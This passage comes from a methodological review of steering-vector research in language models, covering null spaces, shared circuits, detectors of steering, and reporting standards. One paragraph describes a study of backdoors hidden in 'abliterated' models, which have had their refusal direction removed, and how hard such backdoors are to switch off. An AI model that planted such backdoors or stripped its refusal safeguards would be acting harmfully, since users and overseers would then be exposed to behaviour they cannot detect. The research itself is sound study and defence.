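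The paper emphasises that the middle column is always smaller than the last, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. This follows from the design of the test. Adding a perpendicular vector (the middle column) changes the activation by one vector length. Replacing the steering vector with a random one (the last column) changes it by about √2 vector lengths, because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. A model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The five ratios on Qwen are 0.67, 0.71, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73.

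Llama's ratios are lower because its steering vectors moved the logits farther than perpendicular vectors did. This is some evidence that Llama is less sensitive to random directions, though they still have a substantial effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the effect of a perpendicular vector to turbulence in a steady wind, because it changes the output without pushing the trait in a consistent direction. This is a reasonable explanation of why the classifier scores hardly changed. But it means the two vectors are equivalent only for one trait score, not for the output as a whole. Steering with a vector that has a large perpendicular part might make the model's answers just as polite but its arithmetic much worse.

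### How large the null space is

Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the null space takes up about 94 percent of the activation space in Llama and 86 percent in Qwen. They got these figures by running 200 prompts through each model, counting the directions along which the activations varied appreciably, and treating the rest as null, rather than by computing them from the Jacobian.

This method finds directions along which the prompts' activations don't vary, but later layers may still depend on those directions. For example, an activation entry that equals 5 for every prompt has no variance, but changing it to 50 could ruin the output. Also, 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90 percent of Qwen's 2,048 would count as null regardless of how the later layers worked. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't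 verify whether this space matches the null space of the Jacobian.

The reported percentages also don't follow from the paper's own numbers. At a quarter of the depth, it finds 57 active directions in Llama and 139 in Qwen, which would make 98.6 and 93.2 percent of the space null, respectively. Dividing by 1,000 instead of the number of dimensions gives the published figures of 94.3 and 86.1 percent. Correcting this error makes the supposed null space larger, but the calculation still measures the wrong thing.

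*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures the Jacobian more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. It reports the effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the response. The effective rank was 6.7 for the effect of first-layer changes on the final residual stream, and about 436 for the last layer alone. Both are small compared with the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

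A low effective rank doesn't imply a null space, however. Suppose a model responds ten times as strongly to one direction as to each of 99 others. The effective rank is about 20, but every direction has an effect, and a vector along a weak direction moves the output as far as a vector one-tenth as long along the strong direction. A language model also has many more logits than activation entries, so the dimensions of J don't force it to have a null space.

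The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent in general only if v₀ is inert for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts won't resolve the ambiguity, but this assumes that the model is sensitive to the same directions on every prompt.

Sarkar and Deka (2026) found weak evidence against that assumption. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, they estimated an effective rank of about 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, based on sensitivity averaged over many texts. They inferred this from how many sparse features affected the output, and their 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 4,225, so its upper end exceeds the number of dimensions.

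*Shaped SAEs* (2026) instead finds that a small number of directions account for most of the effect. It averages the Jacobians themselves, so a direction's effects can cancel out if it raises a logit on one prompt and lowers it on another. A direction can therefore appear to have no effect in this average even if it matters on every prompt. Sarkar and Deka's measure avoids this cancellation by averaging squared effects.

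The claim holds only approximately. Many directions probably have weak effects at any one layer, so adding a short vector along one of them changes little. This prevents a behavioural test from identifying one exact direction, but it doesn't make most directions interchangeable.

### Different vectors and shared circuits

Vectors with low cosine similarity can also act through the same parts of a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One was a mean difference, one was trained on example responses, and one was trained on pairs of opposite responses. All three acted at the same layer, and their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

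For each of the three steering vectors, researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries the steering effect. To test a circuit, they kept its connections at their steered values and reset all the others to their unsteered values. For the mean-difference vector, roughly 10 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and a circuit found for one vector also worked for the other two. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

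The vectors may share a small part that produces most of their effect. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the remaining entries overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. In Gao and colleagues' results on answer letters, a small part of the vector also produced nearly all of the letter effect.

Vectors that share a circuit can still differ in strength. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier results in which both kinds of trained vector outperformed the mean-difference vector. They studied only refusal, so it isn't clear how much of the overlap is specific to refusal. A vector for politeness at the same layer might use many of the same connections.

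*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes steering vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vectors performed similarly, and all except the last layer's shifted the final activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. But the earlier vectors didn't simply turn into the later ones as they passed through the model, which suggests that they reached the same result by different mechanisms.

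### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors

A 2024 experiment shows that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. It started with a vector at layer 8 that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python code. It then used gradient descent to search for new vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, roughly 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

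The model may still have fewer than 800 representations of code, because the 800 vectors could all act through one shared direction. The squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction sum to at most 1, so if all 800 shared one coding direction equally, each could have a cosine of up to 0.035 with it. The new vectors were about 20 units long, so each could move activations 0.7 units along that direction. The original vector was 7 units long and would need a cosine of only 0.1 to move them as far. When the experimenter shortened some of the new vectors to 7 units, they stopped working.

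A single shared linear direction can't account for how the effect depends on vector length. The average of the first 20 vectors should move activations as far along that direction as a typical vector in that set does, but it produced code only after the experimenter multiplied it by √20 to restore the original vectors' length.

Like Hewitt's vectors, these were deliberately produced by optimisation. They show that very different vectors can have similar effects, but not that ordinary extraction methods find such vectors.

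Perpendicular directions can also interact. A change along one of them at layer 8 may cause a change along the other by layer 12. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of separation in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one barely affects the model's representation of the other. In Gemma 2 2B, they found several directions that were independent of the mean difference and of one another, and that still affected refusal more than random vectors did. Each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect.

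This non-uniqueness differs from the kind the null space produces, where v + v₀ works because it contains v and v₀ has no effect. Independent directions suggest that the model has several mechanisms for the same behaviour. If so, there is no single true refusal direction.

### Several concepts in one mean difference

One vector can also have several different effects. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tried to split mean differences into their parts. They matched each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on the resulting differences.

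One of Hiramatsu and colleagues' mean-difference vectors contrasted answers to biomedical questions with answers to ordinary instructions. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, it split into features for cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. To measure how consistent each vector was, they had a language model name the concept that steering introduced into each of 128 answers, then computed the average similarity of these descriptions. The similarity was 0.21 for the mean difference and 0.33 on average for the four features. The features were more consistent than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer.

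Part of this advantage comes from selection, because the researchers kept only features that steered consistently in an earlier test. When they applied the same selection to randomly chosen pair differences, the ones that passed also did better than the mean difference in five of seven cases. The SAE features still did better than the random differences in six of the seven cases, and 36 SAE features passed the selection, compared with 13 random differences.

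The parts of a mean difference can work against each other. Hiramatsu and colleagues computed another vector by subtracting safe answers from unsafe ones. In three of four settings, this vector left the score for complying with harmful requests the same or slightly lower, although one would expect it to raise the score. The unsafe answers apparently also contained language about requests being illegal or unethical, and the researchers found SAE features for this language.

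Removing one such feature, which represents rejection, from the vector raised compliance at the earlier layer of each model. On Qwen, the compliance score was 0.02 without steering, 0.06 with the original vector and 0.35 with that feature removed. On Llama, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.08. Removing the feature made little difference at the later layers.

A steering vector may have no visible effect because it contains two components whose strong effects cancel, or because it is irrelevant to the behaviour being measured. These two kinds of vector look equivalent in a behavioural comparison, but removing a component or testing another outcome can distinguish them.

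The decomposition isn't unique either, and Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim to have found the true parts of the vector. Changing the random seed gave them broadly similar concepts but different numbers of features. On one vector, enlarging the SAE from 16 to 128 features raised the number of usable ones from 7 to 33. Replacing the SAE with singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, gave features that were similarly consistent but had different meanings.

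### Vectors shown to a trained detector

Some models can learn to distinguish between vectors from different extraction methods. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven models to report steering vectors added to their activations and name the concept each one represented. These vectors were mean differences between a prompt about one of 500 concepts and prompts about neutral words such as "table". The models also trained on random vectors of matching length, which they learned not to report. On new concepts, the best model detected 95.5 percent of the vectors and never reported one when none had been added.

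They then gave the trained version of Gemma 2 9B vectors from other extraction methods, all scaled to the same length:

| Extraction method | Cosine with the mean difference | Vectors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| PCA | 0.29 | 1% |
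| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random | 0.00 | 0% |

The detector detected vectors close to the mean difference, whichever method produced them, and missed nearly all the others. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to the direction it produces. For example, the logistic probe and the linear discriminant should roughly agree given enough data, but here one was close to the mean difference and the other was far from it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used only 17 prompt templates per concept, so each vector's direction probably depended on the details of the fitting.

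The low detection rate for PCA doesn't show that PCA vectors steer differently. The researchers trained the detector only on mean differences, and they didn't measure how well each type of vector steered. PCA on the texts about a single concept may mostly capture differences between the templates, in which case the vectors barely represent the concept.

Still, the result shows that whether two directions are equivalent depends on the test. A PCA vector and a mean difference might give equal politeness scores, but the trained model would give different answers for the two when asked whether anything had been added to its activations. Equivalence also depends on the model's weights. Before finetuning, none of the seven models detected more than about 8 percent of the vectors. Training the later layers changes the Jacobian, so a direction that had no effect on an answer before training can have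 one afterwards.

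## What a report must state for results to be comparable

When two studies reach different conclusions about whether a concept can be steered, readers can find the reason only if both studies describe their extraction methods in full and test the resulting vectors in similar ways. Researchers have proposed standards since at least 2024, but most cover how to test a steering vector rather than how to report its extraction.

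### Early recommendations

In 2024, Pres and colleagues listed four properties that most tests of steering lacked:

- The test should resemble the intended use, such as open-ended writing. A multiple-choice test can reward a vector that only changes the answer letter.
- It should take into account the probabilities that the model gives to different answers. One sampled answer can look good or bad by luck.
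- Scores should be comparable between behaviours. Otherwise a behaviour can seem easy to steer merely because its scale is generous.
- It should include baselines, so that steering doesn't get credit for what the model would have done anyway.

They used a test with all four properties and found that mean-difference vectors were less effective for several behaviours than earlier papers had reported. Researchers from the same groups also urged others to use shared benchmarks, because most new methods had done well mainly on their own datasets.

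Tan and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had not studied how much a vector's effect varies between inputs. They thought the lack of error bars may have led to over-optimistic claims.

A prompt is often the most useful baseline. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) advises researchers to start with one and to calculate how much computation steering takes instead of assuming that steering has an advantage. The paper estimates that even a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1 percent to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. A steering vector adds less, but the difference is too small to matter.

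### The August 2026 audit

Wu, Zhao and Chen set out four rules in their study of steerable concepts and applied them to 17 models from five developers, ranging in size from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

| Rule | What it requires | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out selection | Choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of data and score them on another | Counting lucky choices as part of the effect |
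| Comparable units | Scale the direction to length one and set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length | Mistaking a longer vector for a better one |
| Specificity | The Paris direction must favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither | Crediting a concept with the effect of any disturbance |
| Null comparisons | Compare scores with those for shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and give confidence intervals | Mistaking chance for an effect |

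Using held-out data made a large difference for single neurons. In one model, the neurons that best detected a concept had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to find them and about 2 on new data, where several did worse than neurons chosen for a made-up concept.

The main result concerned the apparent trend for larger Qwen3 models to be easier to steer. Under the rules, steering worked at every size, but the effect rose by only 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.73), so the data are compatible with either no trend or a moderate one.

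Wu, Zhao and Chen also counted the share of concepts that passed the specificity and null tests:

| Qwen3 model | Layer and strength picked by hand | Layer and strength chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Steering seems to collapse in some of the larger models with the hand-picked setting, but it works about equally well in most of them with settings chosen on other concepts. Part of this stability may come from a larger sample. The figures in the middle column are all multiples of one-eighth, which fits the eight concepts in the initial tests, while the last column covers 24. With eight concepts, the measured pass rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true rate is one-half.

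The search for the best layer also covered only layers at 40, 60 and 80 percent of the depth, and every model did best at 80 percent, the deepest option. When the best setting is at the edge of the range searched, a better one may lie outside it, so papers should state the range as well as the best setting.

### Confidence intervals for concepts and for models

The interval from −0.11 to 0.73 comes from resampling the concepts. It shows how much the slope might change with other concepts but not with other models, and the five models differ a lot. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these five numbers gives nearly the same slope, but with an interval from about −3.7 to 4.3. Wu, Zhao and Chen warn that the models come from separate training runs, so the slope doesn't isolate the effect of size.

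A follow-up experiment gave the same slope of 0.31, but its interval, from −2.87 to 4.05, was eight times as wide as the earlier one. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the extra width to using three test prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by at most about 40 percent.

That experiment combined two ways of expressing the steering strength with two ways of choosing the layer and strength, and none of the four combinations showed a significant trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that the original trend needed three mistakes at once, and that correcting any one of them removes it: raw units, a fixed setting, and a score based only on the target word's probability. But all four combinations used the corrected score, so the experiment can't show whether correcting only the units, or only the setting, would have removed the trend. Testing that requires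 all eight combinations of units, setting and score.

Only one of the four phenomena in the audit held up in every model without depending on a choice of method. Linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of all 17 models. This was also the only test that involved no intervention or neuron selection.

### Controls and written answers

The four rules don't cover damage to the model's other abilities. Wu, Zhao and Chen scored the probabilities of target words after short prompts and chose the setting with the largest effect. The lowest steering strength they tried in the main search was a quarter of the activation's length, and their procedure had no check to reject a setting that ruined longer answers.

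The backdoor study by Harabor and colleagues shows the value of both random controls and written tests. They worried that someone could add a backdoor to a model while removing its refusal direction. A user would have trouble noticing the backdoor because the model's weights would differ from the original's anyway. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their refusal direction.

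The probe direction from six generic questions did no better than random directions. Without those random controls, any backdoor that the probe direction switched off would have looked like evidence for the probe. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

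Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, measured how large this blind spot can be. They trained two kinds of vector to make Gemma-2-9B mention a concept, one applied to every token and the other to only four tokens of the prompt. They then tested the steered model on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on arithmetic problems with written solutions.

| Condition | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written arithmetic |
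|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0% | 93.0% |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 62.1% | 88.6% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Vector at every token | 54.2% | 8.6% |

The two vectors appeared equally harmful on the multiple-choice test, but in written arithmetic the vector at four tokens left most of the model's ability intact, while the vector at every token destroyed it. Part of the difference comes from strength, because the vector at every token also steered better on these long prompts (0.64 against 0.49 on AxBench's scale). On Qwen2.5-32B, however, the vector at four tokens steered better and did far less damage.

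Side effects can also appear in behaviour unrelated to accuracy. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) evaluates steering methods on 17 datasets covering seven aspects of safety, including bias, hallucination and social behaviour. Few researchers will run all of these, but someone testing a politeness vector could at least check whether it affects sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

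### A reporting sheet

The sheet below combines the proposals above with the causes of disagreement described in earlier sections. No journal or research group has adopted it as a standard. The last column shows example entries for an invented experiment that compares two ways of extracting a direction, the mean difference and PCA, for steering an 8-billion-parameter chat model towards politeness.

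| Item | What to state | Invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Source, number, and number of separate topics, authors or templates | 300 pairs of emails about 60 situations, written by a language model and matched for length |
| Reading site | Layer and token, and whether layers count from 0 or 1 | Output of layer 14 of 32, counting from 1, averaged over the email |
| Writing site | Layers and tokens | Output of layer 14, every token of the reply |
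| Estimator | Formula, centring and handling of signs | Mean difference; PCA of pair differences with random signs, then centred, with polite emails on the positive side |
| Reliability | Split-half agreement | 0.93 for the mean difference and 0.90 for PCA, split by situation |
| Length | Unit of the coefficient and distance moved | 8 percent of the activation's length for the mean difference, 10 percent for PCA |
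| Tuning | Settings tried for each method, and on which data | Six layers and five strengths for each, 100 validation requests, fluency loss of at most 5 points |
| Effect | Scores with baselines, on new inputs | Politeness out of 100: unsteered 52, prompted 81, mean difference 73, PCA 70 |
| Random directions | Number, length and range of scores | 19 for each length: 50 to 55 |
| Shuffled labels | The same | 19 for each method: 48 to 57 |
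| Repeats | Range over new draws of texts | Five draws: 70 to 76 for the mean difference, 69 to 71 for PCA |
| Spread over inputs | Share of inputs on which steering backfired | 14 percent for the mean difference, 19 percent for PCA |
| Side effects | Written tasks as well as multiple choice | Arithmetic: from 80 percent to 74 and 76. Knowledge questions: from 65 to 64 for both |
| Released files | Vectors, texts, code and exact model version | All of these, with the control vectors and the grader's instructions |

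The mean difference beats PCA by 3 points on average. If the differences in the five draws were 4, 7, −1, 5 and 0, the 95 percent interval for the average difference would run from about −1 to 7, so the experiment wouldn't establish which estimator is better. It would still show that both steer the model, that a prompt works better than either, and that a knowledge test alone would not have detected most of the damage.

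The entry for length should also give the strengths used in training. The supervised steering vector, which came last in AxBench, scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B when trained with a fixed coefficient of 1. In scores that Bao and colleagues collected from two papers, a vector trained with the same objective but a range of strengths reached 0.788. Other details may have differed between the papers, but the name of the objective isn't enough to predict the result.

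Tuning can be easy to overlook when it happens before the vectors are trained. Choosing a steering strength after training takes hundreds of steered answers for each vector. Bao and colleagues avoid this step by learning the strength together with the direction, but their method needs a search over learning rates and starting values. They ran that search on three concepts and reused the chosen values for all the others. This takes less compute when there are many vectors, but the search still counts toward the total amount of tuning.

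Releasing the vectors lets other researchers run tests that the original paper left out. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues released collections of mean-difference and ReFT-r1 vectors as large as the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Anyone can measure the angles between the vectors or try them at other strengths. Testing other strengths matters because, as Hewitt showed, one direction can steer for different tasks when scaled to different lengths.

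### How many random directions, and how to shuffle labels

The invented experiment uses 19 random directions so that an extracted direction no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. Wu, Zhao and Chen used five, which gives such a direction a 1 in 6 chance.

Random directions are a weak control, so it helps to shuffle the labels as well. The researcher swaps the polite and impolite labels in some pairs, then computes the direction as before. The resulting direction reflects the subjects and style of the texts but should not point towards politeness.

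With contrastive pairs, however, the usual way of shuffling can fail. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and let εᵢ be +1 or −1 at random. The shuffled mean difference is

s = (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ

On average over the random signs and pairs,

E[ssᵀ] = (Cov(d) + δδᵀ)/N

This is the matrix from sign-flipped PCA, divided by the number of pairs, N. It still contains the true difference δ. In the two-dimensional politeness example with well-matched pairs, 84 percent of the shuffled vector's expected squared length lies along δ. In about half of all shuffles, the vector lies within 24° of the politeness direction or its opposite. The shuffled vector is short, but researchers normally scale it to the length of the real one, and at that length and angle it has a strong effect on politeness. Using more pairs doesn't fix this, because N affects only the shuffled vector's length before scaling.

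A researcher who saw such a control steer strongly might wrongly conclude that the real vector's effect was an artefact. Swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs prevents this. The signs then add up to zero, so δ cancels and only the variation between pairs remains.

### A crossed design

Readers can use a reporting sheet to see how two studies differ, but not to determine which difference caused their results to disagree. That requires a crossed design, in which researchers test every combination of estimator, dataset, layer, random draw of texts, and concept. They tune the steering strength separately for each combination so that differences in vector length aren't mistaken for differences between estimators.

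They can then divide the variation in steering effects among the choices. Suppose that two estimators and two datasets give these invented gains in politeness:

| Estimator | Matched pairs | Unmatched pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| PCA | 19 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Average | 19.5 | 11 | 15.25 |

The estimator accounts for 33 percent of the variation and the dataset for 42 percent. The remaining 25 percent is an interaction, meaning the gap between the estimators depends on the dataset. The gap is 1 point on matched pairs and 14 points on unmatched pairs, so two studies that each used only one kind of pair would correctly report very different gaps.

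No published study seems to have crossed all five choices. AxBench is nearly as large as such a study would be, but it has only one training set for each concept. It also uses different concepts for each layer, so differences between layers partly reflect differences between concepts. Braun and colleagues crossed seven prompt types with 36 behaviours, but used only one estimator and one layer.

Kocielnik and colleagues probably came closest. They tested nine extraction methods on four models at the same steering strength, but they analyzed the sources of variation only for the cosine similarity between directions, not for the steering effects. Six of the nine methods also used the same estimator, so the study wasn't designed to separate the effect of the estimator from that of the texts.

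### What the design would cost

A full version might use four directions (mean difference, PCA, a probe and a random direction), four datasets, six layers, five draws of texts and 20 concepts. That makes 9,600 combinations. If each one needs 100 answers for tuning and 100 for testing, the model must generate 1.92 million answers. At 200 tokens per answer and 3,000 tokens per second, this takes about 36 hours on one graphics processor. Grading the answers with another language model would probably cost more than generating them.

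This experiment is large but not unusual. With 14 steering strengths, five instructions for tuning and five for testing, AxBench needed at least 150,000 answers for each method that used a steering vector, so eight such methods would need at least 1.2 million.

A much smaller design can answer the main question almost as precisely. Let V_D, V_C and V_S be the variances of the gap between two estimators across datasets, concepts and draws of texts. With D datasets, C concepts and S draws for each combination, the variance of the average gap at one layer is about

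V_D/D + V_C/C + V_S/(DCS)

Suppose that each source of variation has a standard deviation of 6 points. With four datasets, the average gap has a standard error of 3.3 points for 20 concepts and five draws, and 3.8 points for eight concepts and two draws. In the second case, raising the number of draws from two to 100 would lower the standard error only to 3.7 points, while doubling the number of datasets would lower it to 3.0.

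A reasonable minimum is two estimators and a random direction, four datasets, three layers, two draws and eight concepts. That makes 576 combinations and about 115,000 answers, or 6 percent of the full design. Two draws are the fewest that can separate sampling error from real interactions.

The small design is better for comparing estimators than for measuring how much datasets differ in general, since four datasets give only a rough estimate of that variance. It also covers just one model. Most of the work would go into preparing the texts, because eight concepts with four datasets each require 32 sets of contrastive pairs. The datasets also have to differ in more than their wording, because four sets generated from the same templates would make the estimators look more consistent than they are.
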